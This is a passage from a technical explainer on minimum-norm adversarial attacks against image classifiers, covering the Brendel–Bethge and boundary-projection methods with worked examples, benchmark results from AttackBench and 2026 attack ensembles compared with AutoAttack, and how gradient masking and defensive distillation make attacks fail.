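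The step starts as the vector d to the clean image. The number μ cancels as much of the movement across the plane as necessary, and λ shortens the step until it fits in the trust region. If the step already fits, λ is zero.

When no pixel reaches a limit, both numbers have exact formulas. The step first moves straight to the plane, a distance of |m(x̃)|/‖b‖₂. It then moves along the plane towards the point nearest to the clean image, until it reaches that point or uses up the radius.

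Brendel's code starts from this case and computes the step without the pixel range. It sets any pixel that would leave the range to the nearest limit, holds it there, and subtracts the contribution of these fixed pixels from the radius and from the plane condition. It then recomputes the step for the remaining pixels, up to 20 times. According to Brendel and colleagues, a few rounds are enough to reach the optimum, and the calculation adds little to the attack's running time. They first considered general-purpose solvers but found them too slow and numerically unstable for so many pixel values.

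### A worked example

In the two-pixel example, the clean image is (0.2, 0.2), the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the binary search has ended at (0.1, 0.9). The trust region limits each step to a length of 0.3. The margin is zero at the start, so each step must satisfy b·δ = 0 and therefore runs along the boundary.

The vector to the clean image is d = (0.1, −0.7). With b = (−1, −1), subtracting μb adds μ to each entry. The entries must sum to zero, so μ = 0.3 and d − μb = (0.4, −0.4). This vector has length 0.566, so the attack divides it by 1 + λ = 1.886 to reduce its length to 0.3. In the second step, μ is again 0.3, but the remaining distance along the boundary is 0.266, which is within the trust region, so λ is zero.

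| Step | Step taken | New image | Distance to the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.707 |
| 1 | (0.212, −0.212) | (0.312, 0.688) | 0.501 |
| 2 | (0.188, −0.188) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.424 |

The last distance is the minimum. A third step would be zero, because d is then perpendicular to the boundary.

No pixel reaches a limit in this example. Suppose instead that the clean image is (0.95, 0.2), the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, the current image is (0.6, 0.9) and the trust region is large. Without the limits on pixel values, μ would be 0.175 and the step would lead to (1.125, 0.375), which is not a valid image. With the limits, the first pixel stops at 1, after a change of 0.4. The second pixel must then change by −0.4 to stay on the boundary, so μ rises to 0.3. The step leads to (1, 0.5), the valid image on the boundary that is nearest to the clean image.

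### L∞, L1 and L0

The other three norms share the plane, the pixel range and the trust region, but they call for different solvers.

For **L∞**, the solver runs a binary search over the final distance ε, for which about 20 rounds are enough. Each candidate ε narrows the limits of the pixel range, because every pixel must end within ε of its clean value. The solver then computes the shortest step to the plane within these limits. This step is a multiple of b with each entry clipped to its limits, as in the L2 projection that FAB uses. If the step exists and fits into the trust region, the solver tries a smaller ε, and otherwise a larger one.

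For the L1 norm, the remaining distance is a sum of absolute values, so the formula for each pixel contains soft thresholding around the clean value. A pixel returns to exactly its clean value unless the plane or the trust region has a strong enough effect on it. A general optimisation routine finds the two multipliers. The result may miss the plane slightly, so the code then corrects it by adjusting the single pixel that adds least to the distance.

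For the L0 norm, each pixel can either return to its clean value, which adds nothing to the count of changed pixels, or take the value that best helps meet the plane and trust-region constraints, which adds 1. The code first ignores the trust region and returns all pixels to their clean values. It then changes pixels one at a time, starting with those that can affect the margin most, until it reaches the plane. If the resulting step is too long for the trust region, the code searches for the two multipliers with a derivative-free method, because the count has no useful derivatives.

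In the two-pixel example, the four versions would aim for these points.

| Norm | Distance at (0.1, 0.9) | A nearest boundary point | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.707 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.424 |
| L∞ | 0.7 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| L1 | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| L0 | 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |

In any norm, the plane may be out of reach, either because no valid image lies on it or because it is further away than r. The code then takes the largest step towards the plane that the pixel range and the trust region allow, and ignores the distance to the clean image until it reaches the boundary again.

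### What the trust region does

The plane matches the real boundary only near the current image, so a long step along the plane can leave the boundary. The earlier example illustrates this, with the margin m = 0.3 + 20(a − 0.1)² − 10b², where a and b are the changes to two pixels. As with FMN, a binary search from the misclassified image at (0, 0.3) ends near (0, 0.224).

Without a trust region, the first step from there has a length of 0.149 and leads to (0.111, 0.124). That point is well inside the region of the correct class, with a margin of 0.148. With a trust region of radius 0.05, the step leads to (0.037, 0.190), where the margin is only 0.017. This step is a third as long, and its error is a ninth as large because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance. The perturbation now has a length of 0.194, close to the minimum of 0.191, but the next step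 must bring it back across the boundary.

A radius that is too small wastes queries. In the flat example, the attack has to travel 0.566 along the boundary, which takes two steps with a radius of 0.3 but 19 with a radius of 0.03. It therefore makes sense to start with a large radius and reduce it. Brendel's code sets the radius to an adjustable factor times the number of pixel values, and sometimes halves the factor when progress stalls. Foolbox starts with a default factor of 0.001 and halves it 20 times over a run of 1,000 steps. With the scaling in Brendel's code, the radius for a CIFAR-10 image would start at about 3 and end at about three millionths.

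### Where the search can get stuck

Every step reduces the distance to the clean image as far as the current plane and trust region allow. The attack stops making progress where d is perpendicular to the boundary. This is true at the nearest boundary point, but it can also be true at points that are nearest only within their own neighbourhood.

For example, the misclassified region for the curved margin from earlier sections, m = 1.1 − 10a − 2b + 100ab, has two separate parts. One includes the boundary point nearest the clean image, (0.085, −0.039), at a distance of 0.093. The other is on the opposite side of the clean image, where a is negative and b is large, and its nearest point, (−0.103, 0.173), is at a distance of 0.201.

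A binary search from a starting image at (0.3, 0) reaches the boundary at (0.11, 0), and following the boundary from there leads towards the true minimum. From a starting image at (−0.2, 0.4), the search reaches the boundary of the other part at (−0.091, 0.181), and the attack settles at a distance of 0.201, more than twice the minimum. No choice of trust region helps, because the best step from that point is zero. A single connected boundary can also trap the attack if it bulges away from the clean image between two places where it comes close.

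Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size. If that is typical, a bad starting point makes the final perturbation only a little larger. But this evidence comes from one image and an attack that takes random steps, so it may not hold for other images or for attacks that follow gradients. It is therefore safer to run the attack from several starting images and keep the smallest perturbation.

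An unsuitable starting method can also prevent the attack from running. The collection of usage examples *brendel bethge attack* explains that Foolbox by default finds a starting point by adding noise to the image until the classifier errs. If the classifier never errs, the attack has no boundary to follow and fails too. The recommended remedy is to supply other images from the dataset, so that Foolbox can pick one that the classifier assigns to a different class. There must be enough images, especially for a targeted attack, which needs at least one from the target class. Foolbox still includes all four versions of the attack.

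### Crossing first, then moving along the boundary

An attack can follow the boundary without a misclassified starting image if it first crosses the boundary from the clean side. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) proposed such an attack for L2, called boundary projection, in *Walking on the Edge*. They wanted good results within about 20 gradient computations so that developers could use it during training. In their view, attacks such as DDN lose time by moving back and forth across the boundary.

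In its first stage, the attack follows the gradient away from the true class until the classifier makes an error. The steps start small to keep the perturbation short, and they get longer as the attack keeps failing. With a limit of 20 steps on ImageNet, this stage took three steps on average.

The second stage reduces the perturbation. Let y be the current image, p = y − x its perturbation, and g the gradient of the true class's log-probability at y, scaled to length 1. The attack also uses a factor γ below 1 that grows towards 1 over the run, so that the changes become smaller. It distinguishes two cases:

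- **The classifier is wrong.** The attack moves within the plane through y that is perpendicular to g, where the loss stays the same to a first approximation. It moves towards the point of this plane nearest to the clean image, and stops when the perturbation has shrunk to γ‖p‖₂ or when it arrives at that point.
- **The classifier is right.** The attack moves against g until the perturbation has grown to ‖p‖₂/γ.

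For the first case, let q = p·g. The nearest point of the plane is then v = x + qg, and the new image is

v + √(max(γ²‖p‖₂² − q², 0))·(y − v)/‖y − v‖₂.

If y already equals v, the attack stays where it is. In the second case, the new image is

y − (q + √(‖p‖₂²/γ² − ‖p‖₂² + q²))·g.

In the flat two-pixel example, suppose the first stage ends at (0.3, 0.8), which is 0.608 from the clean image, and γ stays at 0.9. The plane through this image is x₁ + x₂ = 1.1. The first step moves to (0.385, 0.715), which is 0.547 from the clean image, and the second to (0.55, 0.55), which is 0.495 from it. From a correctly classified image such as (0.45, 0.5), the other rule moves to (0.481, 0.531), just across the boundary.

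The attack then stays at (0.55, 0.55), although the boundary is only 0.424 away. Its plane runs through the current image rather than along the boundary, so it removes the excess length caused by a wrong direction but not the excess caused by going too far. The Brendel–Bethge attack avoids this because its plane condition removes most of the margin at each step. On a real network, curvature and rounding also change the loss from step to step, so boundary projection does not necessarily get stuck this way. A final search along the line to the clean image, as in FAB, would remove the overshoot in any case.

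Zhang and colleagues compare their method, boundary projection, with PGD. PGD reduces the classifier's confidence in the true class while keeping the perturbation at a fixed size, whereas boundary projection reduces the perturbation's size while keeping the confidence roughly fixed.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Zhang and colleagues also required the result to be a real image file, in which every value is one of 256 levels. This matters for small perturbations. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, changes each value by only a fifth of a grey level, which ordinary rounding would remove completely.

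Their attack therefore rounds the image after every step in the second stage, so that later steps can compensate. It also adjusts the step lengths to the rounding. When the classifier mislabels the image, the attack searches for a scale at which the rounded perturbation has the intended size. When the classifier labels the image correctly, the attack makes the step at least 0.1 long, because rounding would probably cancel a shorter one. The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbations on ImageNet. All versions succeeded on every image.

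| Rounding | 20 gradient computations | 100 gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement comes from rounding early. Without it, even five times as many gradient computations hardly help, because the final rounding undoes the finer adjustments.

### Which side to start from

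Starting from the clean image avoids the search for a suitable starting image and tends to lead to a nearby part of the boundary. But the first stage of boundary projection relies on gradients at and around the clean image. In the example with the margin 0.3 + 20(a − 0.1)² − 10b², boundary projection would change only a and never cause an error, like the other attacks that start from the clean image. The Brendel–Bethge attack needs gradients only near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect them to be more reliable.

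A tester can also combine the two approaches, because the Brendel–Bethge attack can start from another attack's output. If the tester keeps the smaller of the two perturbations, the combination can't do worse than the first attack alone. However, the second attack stays in the region where the first one ended. In the example with two separate misclassified parts, it would remain in the more distant part if the first attack ended there.

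## How the attacks compare in tests

Nobody knows the smallest perturbation that makes a real network misclassify an image, so researchers can only compare attacks with one another. The outcome depends on which models they choose, how carefully they tune each attack and how many queries they allow it.

### The Brendel–Bethge attack and its rivals in 2019

Brendel and colleagues ran their attack and seven others on six models, with 1,000 images for each. Three models classify MNIST digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained one of them on L∞ attacks, another has a provable defence, and the third uses distillation, which trains a network with softened class probabilities. The other three are Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a network trained with logit pairing (a variant of training on attacked images) to classify reduced ImageNet photographs, and an undefended ResNet-50.

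Each attack was run five times per image at every setting tested. SparseFool, a sparse version of DeepFool, was tested at one setting and the Carlini and Wagner attack at 96, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the Carlini and Wagner results.

The table shows the untargeted results. The L2 columns give the median perturbation size. The L∞ columns give robust accuracy at a budget chosen for each model so that the best attack left accuracy near 50%. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

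| Model | L2: Carlini and Wagner | L2: DDN | L2: Brendel–Bethge | L∞: PGD | L∞: PGD with Adam | L∞: Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
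| ImageNet at 64 × 64, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack is first or joint first on every model, but its lead varies greatly. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, its L2 perturbations are 28% smaller than DDN's and about a third the size of Carlini and Wagner's. On the CIFAR-10 network, its L∞ lead is 0.1 percentage points, or one image in a thousand.

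Part of the Brendel–Bethge attack's L∞ lead over PGD may come from the loss, because PGD ran on cross-entropy, which is usually weaker than the margin that the Brendel–Bethge attack follows. The optimiser matters too. Brendel and colleagues tested a version of PGD that uses Adam, which adapts the step for each pixel value. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, their attack leads this version by 4.3 points and ordinary PGD by 11.0.

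The L∞ leads are largest on the two ImageNet models, at budgets of 0.0015 and 0.0006. Both budgets are less than half a grey level (0.38 and 0.15), so rounding to whole grey levels would remove the perturbations.

The targeted results are similar. On the L∞-trained MNIST network, the median L2 perturbation sizes were 1.70 for Brendel–Bethge, 2.22 for DDN and 4.79 for Carlini and Wagner. Brendel–Bethge did worse than another attack only in L∞ on the model with logit pairing, where it left 0.9% of images correctly classified at the budget tested and PGD with Adam left 0.6%, a difference of three images.

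### L0 and L1 sizes in the original units

The published L0 figures are small because they are the share of input values that the attack changed, rather than the number. The median is 0.07143 (56 of 784 values) for the L∞-trained MNIST network and 0.00228 (7 of 3,072) for the CIFAR-10 network. The L1 figures are also small because they are not raw sizes.

The L1 figures need scaling as well. On the same MNIST network, the L1 median is 0.00377 and the L2 median is 1.15, even though a perturbation's L1 norm can never be smaller than its L2 norm. If the L1 figures were again divided by the number of input values, the actual L1 median is 0.00377 × 784 = 2.96. The table converts the results on this assumption. EAD is a variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 norm, and the saliency-map attack changes the pixels that most influence the classifier's decision.

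| Model | L1: EAD | L1: Brendel–Bethge | L0: saliency map | L0: Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 15.1 | 3.0 | 179 | 56 |
| MNIST, distillation | 6.0 | 5.5 | 65 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 8.8 | 3.6 | 107 | 7 |

These leads are much larger than those in L2, partly because there were few good sparse attacks in 2019. FMN, σ-zero and the L1 version of Auto-PGD all came later.

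### Speed and sensitivity to settings

In L2, the Carlini and Wagner attack often needed several hundred queries to come close to its final result, compared with 10 to 20 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. DDN was about as fast as Brendel–Bethge or somewhat slower. In L∞, PGD was slightly ahead at first because the Brendel–Bethge attack uses its first few queries to find the boundary, but PGD usually fell behind after about ten queries. For each number of queries, Brendel and colleagues used the settings that worked best at that point, so a tester who has to choose the settings in advance should expect slower progress from all of these attacks.

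The sensitivity test used the best result from eight settings and five repetitions as a baseline. Using one setting instead of eight made the results only 4% worse. Also using one repetition instead of five made them 15% to 19% worse. Results for PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack worsened by about the same amount in both cases.

The attacks differed more when the same setting was used for all the models. The Brendel–Bethge attack's results didn't get any worse, while the Carlini and Wagner attack's worsened by another 16%. Making the Brendel–Bethge attack's trust region 100 times too large or too small worsened its results by less than 15%, but a learning rate that was wrong by a factor of ten worsened the Carlini and Wagner attack's results by almost 50%. Extra computation for the Brendel–Bethge attack is therefore better used for repetitions than for tuning.

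### FMN's comparison with the boundary attacks

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with Brendel–Bethge, FAB, DDN and the Carlini and Wagner attack on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models. They allowed each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run. They report that FMN found smaller perturbations than the earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L∞, and did so faster, while its L2 results were about equal to the best. In L0, they compared FMN only with Brendel–Bethge.

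The set-up may have put the Brendel–Bethge attack at a disadvantage. The attack started from a randomly chosen image of another class, rather than the closest one as in the 2019 experiments, so it may have ended at a worse part of the boundary. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Brendel helped design both attacks.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks on the same models with the same number of queries. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attack designers' own code. The team ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, using the whole test set, and 35 on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. All the attacks were untargeted and used their default settings, apart from a few necessary changes.

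A wrapper around the model counts the queries and stores the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack later returns a larger one. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

The optimality score compares areas under robustness curves. Let A be the area for the attack under test. Let A* be the area for the best curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Both areas extend from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. If ρ₀ is the accuracy on clean images, then

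optimality = (ρ₀·ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeds leaves the curve flat, so A = ρ₀·ε₀ and the score is 0. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1. An attack's overall score is its average across models.

In the earlier example of five images, the smallest distances were 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. This gives ρ₀ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.9 and an average distance A* = 0.40. Suppose an attack finds perturbations of size 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6 for the second, third and fourth images and fails on the fifth. A failure counts as ε₀, so A = (0 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.6 + 0.9)/5 = 0.43, and the score is (0.72 − 0.43)/(0.72 − 0.40) = 0.91.

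The failure on the last image does not lower the score, because the best distance for that image is also 0.9. If the attack had failed on the image at 0.2, the score would be 0.47. The hardest image also sets the scale for all the others. If its distance were 9 instead of 0.9, the same attack would score 0.994. One very robust image can push every score towards 1, so a difference of 0.01 can be important on one model and trivial on another.

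The table shows average scores on CIFAR-10. The FMN and FAB scores are for the versions in AdvLib, a library of attacks, and the Brendel–Bethge scores are for the version in Foolbox.

| Norm | Highest score | FMN | FAB | FAB without the model that obscures its gradients | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.98 (σ-zero) | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| L1 | 0.93 (PDPGD) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
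| L2 | 0.93 (DDN and Auto-PGD) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| L∞ | 0.98 (targeted Auto-PGD) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

On ImageNet, σ-zero again leads in L0, DDN in L2 and targeted Auto-PGD in L∞. The L1 version of Auto-PGD leads in L1. Some attacks need much less computation. EAD scored 0.91 in L1 with about 600 queries per image. VFGA is the fastest attack in L0, but it succeeded on only 64% of images.

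Some of AttackBench's designers also helped to develop σ-zero, DDN and FMN, which it ranks, so the benchmark is not wholly independent. They published their code, so others can check the rankings, but running attacks with default settings favours those whose designers chose good defaults.

### Why the two boundary attacks scored so differently

The Brendel–Bethge scores are poor evidence about the method. The attack needs gradients to follow the boundary, but on four of the five models, Foolbox's version made hundreds of forward passes and almost no backward passes. In L2 on the undefended model, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and it succeeded on 5.4% of images, probably those that the model already misclassified.

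The likely cause is Foolbox's default starting method, which relies on random noise to get the first misclassification. On the one model where this usually worked, the attack scored 0.66 in L1, 0.79 in L2 and 0.91 in L∞, even though it failed on 8% to 19% of images. It might score considerably higher with suitable starting images. Another library's version hardly ran, making at most 24 forward and five backward passes per image.

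Cinà and colleagues list an L1 score of 0.38 for Brendel–Bethge in their summary, but that number is the attack's success rate. Its L1 scores on the five models average 0.24.

FAB's low averages come mainly from the model that obscures its gradients, where it scored 0.02 or less in all three norms. On the other four models, it was about level with the leaders, which are DDN in L2 (average 0.95) and targeted Auto-PGD in L∞ (0.98). It did this with relatively few iterations, since the standard version needs nine backward passes per iteration with ten classes, one for each rival class, and 2,000 queries therefore allow only about 180 iterations.

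### One attack, two libraries

The choice of library can affect the score more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 0.909, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 0.26. Cinà and colleagues attribute the lower score to ART's default of five starts.

That explanation is probably incomplete. In L2, where the same default should apply, ART's Auto-PGD scored 0.96 on two of the five models. The benchmark also lists the original code as the L1 version of Auto-PGD and ART's entry as ordinary Auto-PGD, so the two may differ in their steps and projection as well. In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues credit the 0.909 to AdvLib instead of the original code, but AdvLib's ordinary Auto-PGD averages only 0.81 across the five models.

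Other attacks differ between libraries by similar amounts. In L2, FMN averages 0.91 in AdvLib and 0.54 in Foolbox. The basic iterative method, a predecessor of PGD, averages 0.88 in Foolbox and 0.23 in ART. The original Brendel–Bethge code stops with an error unless it finds a starting point for every image in the batch, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during the projection. A robustness test is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the library and its settings as well as the attack.

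### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testers can reduce their dependence on any one attack by running several and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack does this with a fixed sequence of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.
- FAB.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Scionis and colleagues measured the average number of queries AutoAttack makes per image on 30 models at the standard budgets. The average ranged from 183 on one of the weakest models to 7,566 on the most robust. These figures are consistent with AutoAttack making about 200 queries when it succeeds on an image and nearly 10,000 when it fails, so it uses most of its computation on the failures.

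RobustBench is a set of public leaderboards that rank models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Each ranking uses one fixed budget, and the rankings cover L2 and L∞ but not L0 or L1. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how much a stronger set of attacks could lower the measured accuracy. AutoAttack also has no setting for testers who have only a third of the computation it normally uses, or three times as much.

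### The 2026 attack ensembles

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published an alternative, a set of ensembles built from minimum-norm attacks. They worked with 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet models, nearly all trained on attacked images, with 1,000 images per model. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks and held back the other 13 for testing.

The pool contains seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and the minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. Each supports one to four of the norms. Besides an ordinary run, an attack could have runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, in most cases, five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries.

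For each norm, a greedy procedure divides the total number of queries among these runs:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For every run, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100.
3. Divide the resulting gain in average optimality by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query, and repeat until the total is used up or nothing helps.

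If 200 queries for one attack would raise optimality by 0.10 and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 0.20, the procedure picks the first, because it raises optimality by 0.0005 per query instead of 0.0002. Stopping at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries gives three ensembles, and each larger one extends the one before it.

The procedure gives more queries to attacks that succeed where the others do badly, and these are not always the attacks that perform best alone. DDN shared first place in L2 in AttackBench but received no queries in any L2 ensemble. With a budget of 12,000 queries in L2, about half went to PDGD and a quarter each to ALMA and Auto-PGD. With the same budget, Auto-PGD received 9,000 queries in L1 and 7,500 in L∞, and σ-zero received 8,500 in L0.

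### The ensembles against AutoAttack

The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns show robust accuracy at the standard budgets, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's optimality is at least as high | Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
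|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is the most convincing. Even with 4,000 queries, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image. On the ImageNet model with the largest gap, optimality was 0.937 for AutoAttack and 0.984 for the 12,000-query ensemble.

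In L∞ at the standard budget, the ensemble did better than AutoAttack on only one model, by two images in a thousand. It tied on four models and did worse on eight. One reason may be that the ensemble was built for the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack attacks one budget at a time. For a tester who wants a single L∞ figure at the standard budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger and usually takes less computation.

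The L∞ lead in optimality is also less certain than it appears from the count of ten models. AutoAttack does not produce a distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve falls steeply and then levels off, a straight line between two points lies above the curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. All the L∞ differences are smaller than 0.01, so this approximation could affect some of them.

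Optimality on the held-out models was within 0.004 of optimality on the models in the construction set. This is good evidence that the ensembles work on similar models, but weaker evidence that they work on unfamiliar kinds of defence, because nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same papers or projects as models in the construction set.

### How the budget changes a model's rank

The ranking of models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack changes with the perturbation budget, often by several places. For example, at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together has a robust accuracy of 58.9%, while another trained against L∞ attacks with the help of generated images has 71.1%. At larger budgets, the first model has the higher robust accuracy.

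Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an arbitrary budget. It divides the area under a model's robustness curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieves for each image. The first model scores 0.604 in L2 and the second 0.595, which is nearly a tie, although they differ by 12 points at the standard budget. However, the index gives weight to large perturbations that may not matter for a particular use.

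In L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reverses above the standard budget. Most of the L∞ changes must therefore occur at smaller budgets, where accuracy on clean images has more influence. The choice of norm has a larger effect. The best CIFAR-10 model in L∞ scores 0.877 in that norm, 0.542 in L2 and 0.255 in L1.

### Attacks outside the pool

Neither Brendel–Bethge nor FAB is a separate member of the 2026 pool, although FAB is part of AutoAttack. Optimality is measured relative to the pool, so a score of 0.99 means that an ensemble comes close to the best that these seven attacks can do together, which may still be some way from the true minimum. On one ImageNet model, the 12,000-query L∞ ensemble has an optimality of 0.994, yet AutoAttack left nine fewer images in a thousand correctly classified at the standard budget than the ensemble did.

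The existing tests do not show how much the two boundary attacks would add to an ensemble. Brendel–Bethge had its clearest L2 lead on MNIST, which neither AttackBench nor the 2026 study includes, and almost no lead on the CIFAR-10 network. Its AttackBench scores mostly reflect failed starts. FAB matched the leaders on four of the five CIFAR-10 models, but a high score alone does not make an attack a useful addition, since DDN also scored high and is not in the L2 ensembles.

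A direct test would be to run Brendel–Bethge, starting from real images of other classes, and the targeted version of FAB on the same 30 models, then count how often each finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in the existing pool. The existing results could be reused, because adding an attack can only lower the best distance for each image or leave it unchanged.

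## How gradient masking makes attacks fail

When an attack finds no adversarial image, the model may be robust, or its gradients may be masked. Gradient masking means that adversarial images exist within the budget, but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms of gradient masking. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very long computations, for example when a defence runs a network many times in a row. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks to 8 × 10⁻³¹ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the model contains a step such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, or because the arithmetic is unstable. Random gradients come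 from defences that randomly alter the image or the network at every query, so a gradient computed on one query may be wrong for the next.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. Other models get misleading gradients from training, as did the CIFAR-10 network that was trained on FGSM images and resisted FGSM but not PGD.

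### How confidence erases the gradient

The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, can mask a very confident classifier's gradients even without a long computation. With two classes, if the true class's logit exceeds the wrong class's by m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to the wrong class's logit is that class's probability, e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is the negative of this.

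Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding 2⁻²⁴ or less to 1 gives exactly 1. Once m exceeds ln(2²⁴) ≈ 16.6, the computed probability of the true class is therefore 1 and the loss is 0. The table, which omits the third class, shows what happens to the earlier picture of a cat, with logits of 5.0 for "cat" and 4.2 for "dog", as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Gap | Cross-entropy gradient for "dog" | Cross-entropy gradient for "cat" | Logit-difference gradient (dog, cat) |
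|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 1, −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.00034 | −0.00034 | 1, −1 |
| 25 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1, −1 |
| 150 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 |

At a gap of 8, the gradient is small but has the right direction, so PGD with sign steps works normally. At a gap of 120, the gradient is zero because e^(−120) is smaller than any positive 32-bit floating-point number, so PGD cannot move.

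At an intermediate gap, such as 20, rounding removes the entry for "cat" but not the one for "dog". *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes this fault in standard implementations, including those for the numerical library JAX. The attack then follows the gradient of the "dog" logit alone, which can point the wrong way. Suppose raising two pixels changes the "cat" logit at rates of 5 and −2 and the "dog" logit at rates of 1 and 1. The correct sign step lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which shrinks the gap by 7 times the step size. Without the entry for "cat", the attack raises both pixels, and the gap grows by the step size. Normalising the gradient does not help, because its direction is wrong. The paper's proposed fix computes the loss with a function that stays accurate when e^(−m) is tiny, which keeps both entries until e^(−m) rounds to zero.

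Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of a published CIFAR-10 defence's cross-entropy gradient was zero for correctly classified images. Dividing the logits by a constant solved most of this problem, and it also made PGD effective again in their FAB experiments.

*CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) derives that the gradient vanishes under super-fitting and concludes that the method can withstand future white-box attacks based on cross-entropy. But an attacker can use another loss, and the derivation does not show that super-fitting moves the decision boundary any further from the images.

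A loss that does not saturate, such as the logit difference, can still mislead an attack. The gradient of the logit difference is the sum of two terms, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that one term can dominate the sum and push the attack in a poor direction. For example, the attack may move in a direction where the true class's logit falls steeply at first but soon levels off, even though the rival's logit rises further in the opposite direction.

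### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way to make networks robust. It works as follows:

1. Train a network that divides its logits by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
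3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

During training, the second network must produce logits about T times larger than usual to offset the division by T. A 95% probability for one of two classes at T = 100 requires a logit gap of 100 × ln 19 ≈ 294. Once the division is removed, the probability of the other class is about 10⁻¹²⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

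Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the drop to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰, which is the effect of widening the logit gap by about 69. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also worked against FGSM.

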